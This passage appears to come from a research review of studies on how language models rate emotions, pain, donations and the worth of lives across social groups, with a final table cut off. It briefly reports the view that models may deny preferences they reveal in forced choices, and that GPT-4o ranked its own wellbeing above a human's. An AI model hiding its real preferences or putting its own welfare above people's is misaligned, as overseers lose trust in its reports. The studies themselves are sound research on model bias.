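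The bomb disposal story could directly test whether estimated pain explains the gap in acceptability. Besides rating how acceptable the violence is, the model would estimate, in separate chats, how many hours of severe pain Adam or Anna goes through. If the estimates were the same for both but acceptability still differed by two points, estimated pain could not explain the gap.

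## Emotion and empathy ratings for members of different groups

Some studies describe an event in a person's life and ask a model how strongly that person felt about it, rather than whether it is acceptable to hurt someone. Others ask how much empathy the model has for the person, or how much money it would give them.

A predicted emotion is a factual estimate because it can be wrong. If a woman who lost her job rates her sadness 8 out of 10 and the model predicts 5, the model has underestimated it. The model's rating of its own empathy for her is mainly an affective weight, because no fact about her makes 4 out of 5 the wrong amount. The strict form of typecasting should appear in predicted emotions.

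### A grid of perceivers and experiencers

In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave four models 6,050 short accounts of emotional events, such as a string of job rejections. They named the emotion in each prompt and had the model rate how strongly the person had felt it, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely).

The prompt also gave a group identity to each of two people: the perceiver, whose role the model plays ("You are a white person"), and the experiencer, who describes the event. The researchers tried every combination of the two. They used 18 names for four racial or ethnic groups (including both "a Black person" and "an African American"), 21 nationalities and five religions, plus an unspecified "a person". Averaging over all the events gives a grid with one number for each pair of perceiver and experiencer.

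An in-group advantage and typecasting would produce different grids of ratings. The table shows two invented examples. In one, a model rates emotions higher when the two people share a group. In the other, it typecasts members of group A as agents.

| Perceiver | In-group advantage: A's emotion | In-group advantage: B's emotion | Typecasting: A's emotion | Typecasting: B's emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
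| Member of A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Member of B | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

With an in-group advantage, A and B both average 55 across the two perceivers, whereas with typecasting, both perceivers rate A lower than B. Even a large in-group advantage is therefore not evidence of typecasting.

Hou and colleagues measured the in-group advantage as the average rating for same-group pairs minus the average for different-group pairs. They expressed this gap in standard deviations of the grid, which makes tiny differences look large if a model's ratings hardly vary. Multiplying the gap by the standard deviation converts it back to points on the 100-point scale.

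| Model | Race or ethnicity: gap in standard deviations (points) | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 (27) | 2.40 (29) | 1.97 (37) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 (5.2) | 1.09 (1.5) | 1.26 (3.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.5) | 0.46 (0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.33 (0.3) | −0.19 (−0.2) |

Only Llama-3.1-8B has a large in-group advantage. The bigger model from the same family has almost none, and its religion gaps, like Mistral's, are small enough to be due to chance. All four models are old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have repeated the grid on the leading models.

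It is also unclear whether these numbers represent the model's own estimate of the emotion or its prediction of the perceiver's estimate. The lowest rating in Llama-3.1-8B's nationality grid is for a Palestinian perceiver and an Israeli experiencer, and the rating for a Ukrainian perceiver and a Russian experiencer is also low. A model could estimate the Israeli's sadness accurately and still predict that a hostile observer would understate it. Llama-3.1-8B's gaps generally widened when it was instructed to follow the role strictly, which suggests that the model was at least partly acting out the prejudices it associates with each group.

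People do favour their own groups in this way. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) examined comments on AmItheAsshole, the forum from which Sharma and colleagues took their quarrels. Commenters expressed more warmth and understanding toward posters of their own gender. The difference was in the empathy they expressed, so they may have thought that men and women were equally upset.

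### Whether dominant groups get lower ratings from everyone

If models attributed less feeling to any powerful group, White experiencers should get low ratings from perceivers of every race. The published results don't allow a proper test because they include only heat maps and a description of them, without averages for each group of experiencers. According to that description, Llama-3.1-8B gave Asian experiencers the lowest ratings and Hispanic experiencers the highest, with "a Latina" highest of all. White experiencers did not get the lowest ratings, which counts somewhat against the prediction. The researchers' summary, that minority groups get lower ratings overall, fits the Asian result but not the Hispanic one.

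Even this ranking could come partly from the way the researchers built the grid. They used six names for Hispanic people, five for White people, four for Black people and three for Asian people. A Hispanic experiencer therefore shares a group with 6 of the 18 named perceivers, and an Asian experiencer with only 3. If sharing a group adds 27 points, the number of names alone would raise the Hispanic average above the Asian one by

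27 × (6/18 − 3/18) = 4.5 points

A regression with separate terms for the perceiver, the experiencer and a shared group would remove this problem. A simpler solution is to look only at the ratings made by "a person", which are also closest to the model's own estimate.

A clear result would still be hard to interpret, because race suggests much more than power or a moral record. The grid also averages over twelve emotions, including guilt and pride, which people often feel about things they have done. Typecasting might affect these differently from fear or sadness, so it would be better to analyze the ratings for each emotion separately.

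### Predicted emotions without a role for the model

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) varied only the person telling the story. They combined age, gender and culture into 315 descriptions of that person, hid the emotion word in 300 accounts and had four models guess it. They then used a dictionary of emotional intensities to convert each guess into numbers. The models' guesses were less intense for people from Confucian cultures than for any other group.

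This is closer to the comparison that typecasting requires, and it resembles the low ratings for Asian experiencers in Llama-3.1-8B. A stereotype of East Asians as emotionally reserved would explain both results at least as well as typecasting. The intensity measure is also indirect, because the models named an emotion and did not rate its strength. Replacing "angry" with "ashamed" changes the score even if the model would rate the person's distress the same. The models matched the storyteller's own word only 12% to 18% of the time, so their guesses are poor estimates of what the storyteller felt. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) asked six models a similar question about people from different countries and also collected only the name of the emotion.

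The models also tended to predict weaker emotions when the prompt gave any detail about the person. Llama-3.1-8B similarly gave higher ratings when the prompt didn't specify a group. Comparing "a banker" with "a person" could therefore make bankers seem less emotional for reasons unrelated to banking, so a matched pair should compare a banker with someone in another named profession.

Some evidence suggests that models rate women as more emotional than men in general. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), Claude, answering in Korean, rated women 0.41 points higher than men on a five-point scale of emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The paper reports this gap as d = 2.04 and compares such figures with the gap between men's and women's self-ratings, which is d = 0.98 in the United States. But the model's figure divides the gap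 by the variation between repeated runs (about 0.2 points), while the human figure divides it by the variation between people. If people varied by 0.6 points, the model's 0.41-point gap would be d = 0.7. An association between women and fearfulness could raise a model's estimate of how much a particular woman suffered, but the audit didn't include questions about particular events.

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check against real emotions. It uses about 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag their posts with their mood. Automatic classifiers, including language models, misclassified men's posts as neutral or as expressing the opposite feeling more often than women's.

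Typecasting doesn't easily explain this, because the prompts never stated the writer's gender. Men may express their feelings less clearly in writing. In a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, human readers also chose the wrong emotion more often for men's descriptions (27.8%) than for women's (23.6%). The classifiers had particular trouble with men's loneliness, excitement and fury, so the errors don't fit a simple stereotype of angry men who never suffer. They show that a model can underestimate men's distress without being told that the writer is a man.

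### GPT-4o's empathy for students' stories

For *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr asked 126 students to describe the three best and three worst events of their lives, which produced 756 stories. About 2,600 online participants each read one story and rated their empathy for the storyteller from 1 to 5. GPT-4o rated the same stories.

GPT-4o's average empathy rating was 3.6, compared with 3.2 for people. The difference was larger for the bad events (d = 0.46) than for the good ones (d = 0.22). Neither GPT-4o nor the participants had to estimate how bad each event was for the student, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o thought the students suffered more or just reported more empathy for the same suffering. The prompt may also have raised GPT-4o's ratings, since it included a sample story about losing a job that was given an empathy rating of 4.

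Much of the excess looks like a scale offset in the earlier rating formula. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80 stories, with the human ratings and information about the readers. The model's average rating was then within 0.01 points of the human average, but its typical error on individual ratings fell only from 1.21 to 1.15. Training had mostly lowered all the ratings rather than teaching the model which stories move people. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because readers respond differently.

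UC Santa Cruz's news item *AI chatbots perpetuate biases when performing empathy, study finds* reports that GPT-4o was overly empathetic when told that the person it was talking to was female, and responded more like a typical human when told that the person was male. This would agree with the higher sympathy for women in the retold quarrels.

However, the preprint describes a different experiment, in which the prompt gave GPT-4o itself the gender of one of the human readers. Adding a gender raised the model's average empathy rating by only 0.08 points, and the preprint doesn't compare male and female storytellers. The news item's claim is therefore weak evidence until the researchers publish ratings split by the storyteller's gender.

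Roshanaei and colleagues found that people reported more empathy when the storyteller seemed to share their gender, an in-group advantage that GPT-4o did not show.

### One named child or millions of people

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) studied the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one described person than to a large group known only through statistics. The effect's strength in people is disputed. An earlier meta-analysis found a small effect (d = 0.10), and a large replication found none.

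Raiyan collected almost 52,000 responses from 16 models in ten experiments. In the basic version, a model has $5 and reads either about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali who may starve, or about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. The model then decides how much to donate and rates its reactions, including how upsetting the situation is and how sympathetic it feels.

| Donations in the basic experiment | Models |
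|---|---|
| Significantly more for the named child | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3 70B (base and instruction-tuned), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 |
| No significant difference | Granite 3.3 8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3 8B (base) |
| Always the full $5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) |
| Significantly more for the millions | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2 |

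The pooled effect was d = 0.22, but in some models the effect reversed when the temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, was changed. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at a temperature of 0 (d = 0.44) and the millions at 0.7 (d = −1.57), while GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse. A model's place in the table may therefore depend as much on temperature as on any stable preference.

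Raiyan argues that alignment training, which includes learning from human feedback, strengthens the effect. The main evidence is that the effect size was 1.38 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B and 0.47 for the base model. In dollars, though, the two models were nearly the same, with the tuned model giving the named child $0.99 more and the base model $0.86 more. Most of the difference in effect size comes from the tuned model's answers varying less.

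The experiments give only limited evidence on whether sympathy and help can change independently. In one, fuller descriptions of the children raised donations, and ratings of distress and empathy statistically accounted for about a third of the increase. The rest had no matching change in the ratings. But the models gave the donation before the ratings, so a model may have fitted its ratings to the amount it had already given.

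None of the experiments had the models estimate how much anyone was suffering, so the results can't separate sympathy from the models' beliefs about the facts. The facts also differ between the basic stories. In the story about Rokia, the money will help to provide her with food, education and medical care, while the statistical version doesn't include what a donation would achieve.

A better comparison keeps the story the same and changes the task that comes before it. Models gave the named child an average of $2.84 after doing arithmetic problems and $3.35 after describing their feelings about words such as "baby" and "home". Donations to the millions barely changed. The amount models give to one child can evidently change while the stated facts stay the same, although their unstated estimates of her suffering might have changed too.

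The effect has little to do with typecasting, because the named child and the starving millions are all moral patients. The experiment on cultural distance is more relevant to group differences. It described a sick seven-year-old girl from the United States, Moldova or Mali, and models gave the American $4.08 on average and the Malian $3.80. In the stories, the American girl weighs 35 pounds and the Malian girl 28, so the Malian girl was, if anything, in worse condition. A model that went by the stated harm alone should have given her more. The lower donation could reflect less concern for distant children or a belief that hospital treatment costs more in the United States.

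## Rank, wealth and power of the person harmed

Medical researchers have varied patients' income, but no study outside medicine appears to have changed only a victim's rank, wealth or office and then asked a language model how much the victim suffered. The retold quarrels and the bomb stories varied gender, which also brings in protective norms and beliefs about bodies, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of power.

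Most of the evidence on power comes from asking models whose life to save, and a model could choose to save someone with less power without estimating that powerful people suffer less.

### Status without a question about suffering

A few studies vary status or wealth but don't ask models to rate harm or suffering. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025) started from 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed details about the defendants, victims, lawyers and judges, producing 177,100 versions. Sixteen models then set a sentence for each version. All of them showed bias, especially when the changed details were demographic. If a model gives a longer sentence for hurting one victim than another, it might have estimated more harm, but it might equally have assigned more blame or accurately imitated how courts treat such cases. Adding a question about the victim's suffering to the same prompts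 would supply much of the missing evidence.

*Born With a Silver Spoon?* (2024) presents conflicts involving people in need and asks who is in the wrong. In one, a resident of a drought-stricken area illegally takes water from a municipal pipe, and a neighbour reports it. GPT-4 sided against the resident because stealing breaks the law. In another, a restaurant owner threatens to sue someone who takes discarded food to feed a family. GPT-4 sided against the owner. These questions are relevant to whether hardship makes a person seem less responsible, but not to how much the person suffers.

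Bali, Farsi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Subtle Biases*, asked 12 models how likely members of various groups were to do ethical, unethical and neutral things. The groups included capitalists, socialists and people with different levels of education. The models' answers showed stereotypes about the morals of most groups. In matched pairs, a word such as "capitalist" may therefore change a victim's apparent moral record as well as their apparent wealth.

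### The executive and the homeless person

The largest test of social status uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 dilemmas of this kind, translated them into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. Because models often refuse such questions, the prompt included the start of the answer, up to the words "it should save...".

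Some of the dilemmas required a choice between people of different status. Executives and doctors counted as high, ordinary adults as middle, and criminals and homeless people as low. The seven Llama models chose to save the person of higher status 64% to 72% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, whose choices were closest to people's overall, did so 66% of the time and differed from people mainly on gender, so people seem to lean in a similar way. The models whose choices were furthest from people's, including GPT-4o mini, often favoured high status more strongly.

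At face value, this is the opposite of a lower weight for the powerful. But the low tier mixes poverty with wrongdoing. Suppose that the three pairings of tiers are equally common and that half of the low-status characters are criminals. A criminal then appears in a third of the dilemmas. A model that always sacrificed the criminal and otherwise ignored status would save the higher-status person in

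1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 50% ≈ 67%

of cases, which is in the middle of the Llama range. The result could therefore come entirely from dislike of criminals. Doctors cause a similar problem at the other end, since saving a doctor may also save the doctor's patients.

Typecasting doesn't explain the pattern well either. A doctor who heals people and a criminal who hurts them are both moral agents, so typecasting predicts that both will seem less sensitive to pain than an ordinary adult. Liking and disliking would produce the preference for doctors and against criminals. The executive and the homeless person make a better comparison, but a model's choice to save the executive may reflect a prediction that the homeless person has fewer years left to live.

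Jin and colleagues found that the order of the two options had little effect. Swapping them left the choice unchanged at least 94% of the time in every model except GPT-3 (87%). Rewording had more effect; in the two Llama models they checked, at least four of five paraphrases produced the same choice in 76% of cases.

All 19 models are now old. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models make choices closer to people's in these dilemmas. If that holds for status, newer models should also lean toward saving executives and doctors.

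### Turning choices into exchange rates

Results from a different method suggest the opposite for some powerful groups. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as different numbers of people from two countries surviving an illness. The researchers allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, presented each pair in both orders, and combined the answers.

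They then estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they differ by exactly the combined spread in the denominator, it chooses the better one 84% of the time.

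To compare groups, the researchers fitted a curve for each that relates utility to the number of people saved, N:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

With a logarithm, every doubling of the number adds the same amount of utility. An exchange rate is the number of people from one group whose rescue has the same utility as the rescue of one person from another. If groups X and Y have the same slope a, one X is worth

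exp((bX − bY) / a)

people from group Y.

Because the slope is inside the exponential, a modest preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a model saves one X over one Y 69% of the time, which is a utility gap of 0.5 when the combined spread is 1. With a slope of 0.5, one X is worth 2.7 Ys. With a slope of 0.2, one X is worth 12 Ys. The preference between two individuals is the same in both cases, but with the lower slope, the model's choices depend less on how many people are saved.

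GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth roughly ten American ones. Its full ranking of countries, from most to least valued, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. This is close to the order of income per head, from poorest to richest, so GPT-4o may give less weight to wealthy people. But nationality suggests much more than income, and none of the prompts compared a rich and a poor person from the same country.

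Mazeika and colleagues also compared how models value the wellbeing of particular individuals, using quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one year in full health. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same unit could be used to test the effect of rank, because the prompt fixes the size of the benefit. If a model valued a year of full health less for a chief executive than for a bookkeeper, an assumption that executives feel less pain would not easily explain the difference.

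### Men, white people and immigration officers

The pseudonymous writer Arctotherium (2025) repeated the exchange-rate experiment with newer models and other groups. Most models valued the lives of men, white people and US immigration enforcement (ICE) officers less than other lives. Other law enforcement officers also got less weight. Only Grok treated the groups about equally. The table gives some of the rates.

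| Model | One life from this group | Is worth this many lives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Non-white person | 20 white people |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Black person | 8 white people |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | South Asian person | 18 white people |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Woman | 1.5 men |
| GPT-5 Mini | Woman | 4.35 men |
| GPT-5 | Legal immigrant | 33 ICE officers |

Of these groups, ICE officers come closest to testing the effect of official power, because they can arrest and deport people. But their work is also fiercely debated. A model might typecast them as moral agents because its training text portrays them as wrongdoers, or it might only reproduce the hostility in that text. Tax inspectors or harbour masters would be a better test, because they have official power but are far less controversial.

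In a later test of political labels, Arctotherium found that most models valued environmentalists and socialists over capitalists. This is the closest the series comes to testing wealth, but the link is loose, because a capitalist can be a factory owner or a student who believes in free markets, and the second meaning is more natural in a list of political affiliations.

In the immigration results, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in its list, and "illegal aliens" below every group except ICE officers. The two phrases refer to largely the same people, so a difference in capacity to suffer can't explain the gap. The model's choices evidently depend on the attitude a label conveys.

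These findings and the trolley results are hard to explain with one rule about power. GPT-4o mini was among the models that often favoured people of high status, while the larger GPT-4o valued American lives less than those of any other nationality tested. Models seem to respond differently to a prestigious job, a rich country and a politically charged uniform.

### How much depends on the question

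When a model has to choose between two lives, its answer can't show that it values them equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries. GPT-4o valued all the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked the countries on a four-point scale without one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences in a broader set of comparisons, and the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%.

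A slight preference that appears only when a model can't call two lives equal is a poor basis for saying that it would sacrifice ten people for one. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and they regard its forced choices as evidence of values that the denial hides. They may be partly right, since training could have taught the model to give neutral answers in public.

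An open-ended question can produce yet another result. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), models priced an hour's delay for people in different countries. Under one of the prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose forced choices separated groups sharply, gave $25 for most countries, rich or poor. An hour's delay is trivial next to a death, and $25 may be a default figure, but the answer gives no sign of a general tendency to discount people from rich countries.

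The original prompt is also ambiguous, because it describes some people surviving under option A and others under option B without stating that the group not chosen dies. A model may treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. Adding the deaths to each option reduced GPT-4o's rate from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, a much weaker preference in the same direction. Letting a model reason before it answers also appears to bring the rates much closer to one-to-one.

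Combining both orders of the options cancels out a tendency to answer "A". But an application normally presents the options only once, so their order may decide the outcome even when the combined rate shows no preference.

The value models place on different lives also depends on the surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, which could reason first, to make paired choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of broad categories of outcome stayed mostly the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

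A change of that size would turn a rate of 20 into about 8 or 49, so a very large gap would keep its direction. But a rate of 1.5, like the one between women and men in Claude Haiku 4.5, could fall to 0.6, which would favour men. Trhlik and colleagues also found that, on questions about countries' culture, beauty and similar qualities, all five models favoured richer countries more in the version without context than they did on average. A test of rank should therefore put the same executive and clerk into several ordinary tasks, such as drafting an insurance letter or a news report about an accident.

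### Victims' character and wrongdoers' prestige

If models typecast powerful people, they should also hold those people more responsible for their actions. Liu tested whether prestige changes how five models judge wrongdoers and, in separate stories, whether the models show the virtuous victim effect.

In one of these stories, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales. Her combined score was higher when the classmate broke the iPad, although she behaved the same way in both versions. The increase ranged from 0.5 points in DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5 in an earlier study of people. Each average comes from ten answers to one short story, so the differences between models are uncertain.

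Liu also used stories about a sexual assault. Two of the models rated the woman no higher when she had been assaulted, but they had already given her the maximum, 9 out of 9, in the version without an assault. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no usable ratings of the assaulted woman.

The iPad result fits poorly with typecasting, which predicts less moral credit for a victim, not more. But the ratings may measure only innocence, because Lucia did nothing admirable in either version. To test this, one could add a later scene in which she returns a lost wallet and ask how much praise she deserves. Typecasting predicts less praise for Lucia in the version where her iPad was broken, while the virtuous victim effect predicts more.

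Liu varied the prestige of the accused and of an expert witness, but not of the victim. In an employment discrimination case, models awarded employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation when the company was prestigious, compared with a human benchmark of 3 times. The larger awards may reflect greater blame for the powerful, but they could also be meant to make the penalty equally severe for a company that is presumably richer.

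Prison sentences are a better measure because a year in prison doesn't depend on the offender's wealth. Liu compared a doctor and a receptionist who had each stolen from patients. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more. For three other models, the two sentences differed by about three months or less, and the longer one didn't always go to the same offender. Claude gave no usable answers. People in the comparison study gave the higher-ranking offender about eight months more. Most of these models therefore showed no clear tendency to hold a higher-ranking person more responsible, although that tendency is the first sign one would expect of typecasting by rank.

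### Three explanations of a lower weight

If a model does give a powerful victim's injury less weight or a lower severity rating, it might be estimating that powerful people have less capacity to suffer. It might instead have learned political assumptions about who is vulnerable, or be compensating for advantages that the person or their group has had.

The explanation that the models see some people as less able to suffer has the least support. The exchange rates concern survival, and the prompts specify the same outcome for everyone. The rates also differ between the two labels for unauthorised immigrants, and a belief about how much people can suffer shouldn't depend on the label. However, nobody has asked these models how much a particular injury hurts an ICE officer, so the explanation is untested rather than refuted.

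Political assumptions explain the effect of the labels much better. "Undocumented" suggests someone at risk, while "illegal" suggests an offender. Womick and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives disagree about how vulnerable immigrants and people in authority are, and a model could learn either side's assumptions. But it isn't obvious why a socialist should seem more vulnerable than a capitalist with the same terminal illness. Models may just have learned warmer language about socialists, without any association between socialists and vulnerability.

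Compensation could explain why GPT-4o favoured poorer countries and why so many models gave white people less weight, but it fits some of the detailed results less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued South Asians more than twice as highly as Black people, whereas a model making up for American history would be expected to value Black people more. GPT-5 treated all the non-white groups nearly alike, although their histories differ greatly. A model might be compensating for global poverty instead, but a group label is a crude guide to who is poor.

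Three questions about the same two people would help separate the explanations. Suppose an executive and a clerk of the same age and build each break a wrist on an icy pavement.

| Question | Less capacity to suffer | Assumptions about vulnerability | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is each to be mistreated in the coming year? | No gap | Lower for the executive | No gap |
| How much does the broken wrist hurt each of them? | Lower for the executive | No gap | No gap |
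| If both have the same pain and the same prospects, who should see the doctor first? | No preference | No preference | The clerk |

A clerk may well be easier to mistreat than an executive, so a gap in expected mistreatment isn't necessarily a bias. But political assumptions should vary with the speaker, so this gap should change when the model answers as a conservative and then as a liberal. A general belief about executives' sensitivity to pain should stay about the same.

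A model could still choose the clerk in the third question simply because it is biased against executives. To rule that out, the researcher could describe two executives with the same job and income, one who grew up in foster care and one who inherited the company. A model that compensates for past advantage should put the heir last, while one that is biased against executives should treat the two alike. The prompt would have to state that both are in equal pain, because a model that associates hardship with toughness might otherwise rate the pain of the one from foster care lower.

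## Pain and medical need in patient descriptions

Medicine appears to be the only field in which researchers have varied a person's income and also had language models rate that person's pain. It also allows a cleaner test than most fields, because a researcher can keep the symptoms, pulse and blood pressure the same, change only the description of the patient, and either state the patient's own pain score or leave it out. Clinical guidelines provide an outside standard for treatment but not for pain, which has no objective marker.

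So far, models' pain estimates barely differ by the patient's race or sex. Their treatment advice differs more, especially by housing and income, but treatment depends on cost, access to care and the risk of addiction as well as pain.

### Pain estimates by race and sex

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had 17 models act as physicians and rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. Most rated 50 cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, an earlier benchmark. Each case came in eight versions, with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman as the patient. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them with a first name and pronouns.

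On these cases, the largest average difference between any group and White men was 0.17 points. For 237 of the 238 comparisons, the data rule out a gap of more than 0.25 points. Women's ratings were not consistently higher or lower than men's. Six differences in pain ratings or opioid offers, all favouring Black patients, remained significant after correction within a single model, but none did after correction across the whole study.

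By comparison, harm ratings on a similar scale were 0.29 to 0.47 points higher for women in Sharma and colleagues' retold quarrels. A gap that large would have been easy to see in the medical cases.

The clinical case explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the models' ratings, so the models were not giving every patient the same number. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did.

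The study also shows how easily the choice of names can produce a false result. In a smaller set of cases, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Most of the difference came from one of the two names used for White men, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ratings much like everyone else's. If the study had used only Greg Baker, the result could have looked like a bias against White men.

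The study used whole-number ratings, which can hide a small bias. One small model, Llama 3.2, gave each case in the smaller set the same rating whoever the patient was. The study also didn't test the leading models of late 2026. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to be careful when a prompt mentions race or sex. If so, the same models might be less careful about a patient's job or criminal record, which the study didn't vary.

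### Earlier studies of GPT-4 and Gemini

An earlier study in the journal *Pain*, *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital cases of headache and of abdominal, back and musculoskeletal pain. The researchers rewrote each case for every combination of race or ethnicity and sex, and gave all the versions to both models. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or their choice, order or dose of opioids.

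This agrees with the 2026 results but is weaker evidence. Young and Matthews note that the team didn't measure how much the models' answers varied when nothing had changed, so it's unclear how large a difference the study could have missed. The ratings also seem to have been coarse. GPT-4 most often rated pain as "severe", according to Healthcare IT News' *AI may help improve equity in pain treatment, MGB study shows*, and a model could give two patients that rating even if it estimated that one was in somewhat more pain.

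In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro imitate 222 medical trainees who had rated the pain of one Black and one White patient in an earlier experiment. The prompts gave each trainee's age, sex and year of study. Overall, neither the trainees nor the models rated Black patients' pain significantly lower than White patients' pain. But raters who accepted more false claims about biological differences between the races were less likely to give the Black patient a high rating.

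Deb and Rodman conclude that false beliefs lead models to underestimate Black patients' pain. However, they pooled the models with the human trainees, and their analysis can't show that the pattern holds for GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio comparing GPT-4's pattern with the trainees' runs from 0.00 to more than 1,300. Even a clear result might only show a model's prediction of how a prejudiced trainee would answer.

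### The same pain score, different advice on opioids

In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) also varied income and housing. They gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them from cancer. Each case had either no social label or one of 33, such as "low-income", "unemployed" or "Black and unhoused". The models rated the patient's pain, chose a treatment and estimated several risks.

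In Omar and colleagues' study, the models' average pain scores were almost identical for all the groups. But every case included the patient's own pain score, and the models may have mostly repeated it, which would hide any bias, including a tendency to rate wealthy people's pain as lower. Young and Matthews removed such scores from their main study because four models in a pilot had repeated them in 61% to 100% of their answers.

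The models' advice depended on how the patient was labeled. For non-cancer pain, they recommended opioids in 37.7% of cases with no label, 41.0% with a Black homeless patient and 35.7% with a middle-income patient. The odds ratio for Black homeless patients was 1.73, but the recommendation rate rose by only about three percentage points.

These differences don't show whose pain the models took more seriously. Roughly speaking, a physician should offer an opioid when

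weight × pain relieved > expected harm from the drug

Two patients in equal pain can get different advice because the physician thinks one is more likely to become addicted. The models gave homeless patients a risk score of 4.27 out of 10, compared with 2.84 for patients with no label and 2.52 for high-income patients. The score averages the risks of addiction, drug-seeking and not following instructions. The risk of not following instructions accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between homeless and unlabelled patients.

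Risk might explain why low-income patients, whose risk scores were also raised, got fewer opioid recommendations, but it can't explain why homeless patients got more. The models might give a homeless person's pain more weight. Their recommendations might also reflect an assumption that someone living on the street can't rest an injury and needs a stronger drug, or patterns learned from records of how hospitals treat homeless patients.

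The models evidently still treated patient groups differently for cancer pain, where one would expect smaller differences because guidelines leave less to a clinician's discretion. Omar and colleagues report that most odds ratios moved closer to 1, but the groups were further apart in percentage points, from 77.2% for non-binary patients to 84.8% for Black homeless patients.

The models in the study were also asked whether psychological stress was affecting the patient's pain. In non-cancer cases, they answered "yes" 49% of the time when the patient had no label, 84% when the patient was Black and homeless, and 39% when the patient was White. The models may have attributed more distress to disadvantaged patients, even though the pain scores were the same. But doctors also blame stress for pain when they doubt it has a physical cause, so a "yes" doesn't necessarily indicate sympathy.

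Treatment can also differ by sex when reported pain is similar. In an emergency-department study that Young and Matthews cite, women and men reported similar pain, but 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested lower needs for pain medication for women. Qwen may have estimated less pain for women, but medication needs are partly a decision about treatment, so it may instead have reproduced a habit of prescribing less to women.

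### Urgency, scans and mental health

Omar and much of the same team also studied emergency care more broadly in a *Nature Medicine* paper. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that they more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients.

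None of the questions was about pain. The table shows pooled results from *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier version of the study with 500 cases and 23 social labels. The last column gives a reason other than suffering why a model might treat the groups differently.

| Recommendation | Groups with a significant difference | What else could affect it |
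|---|---|---|
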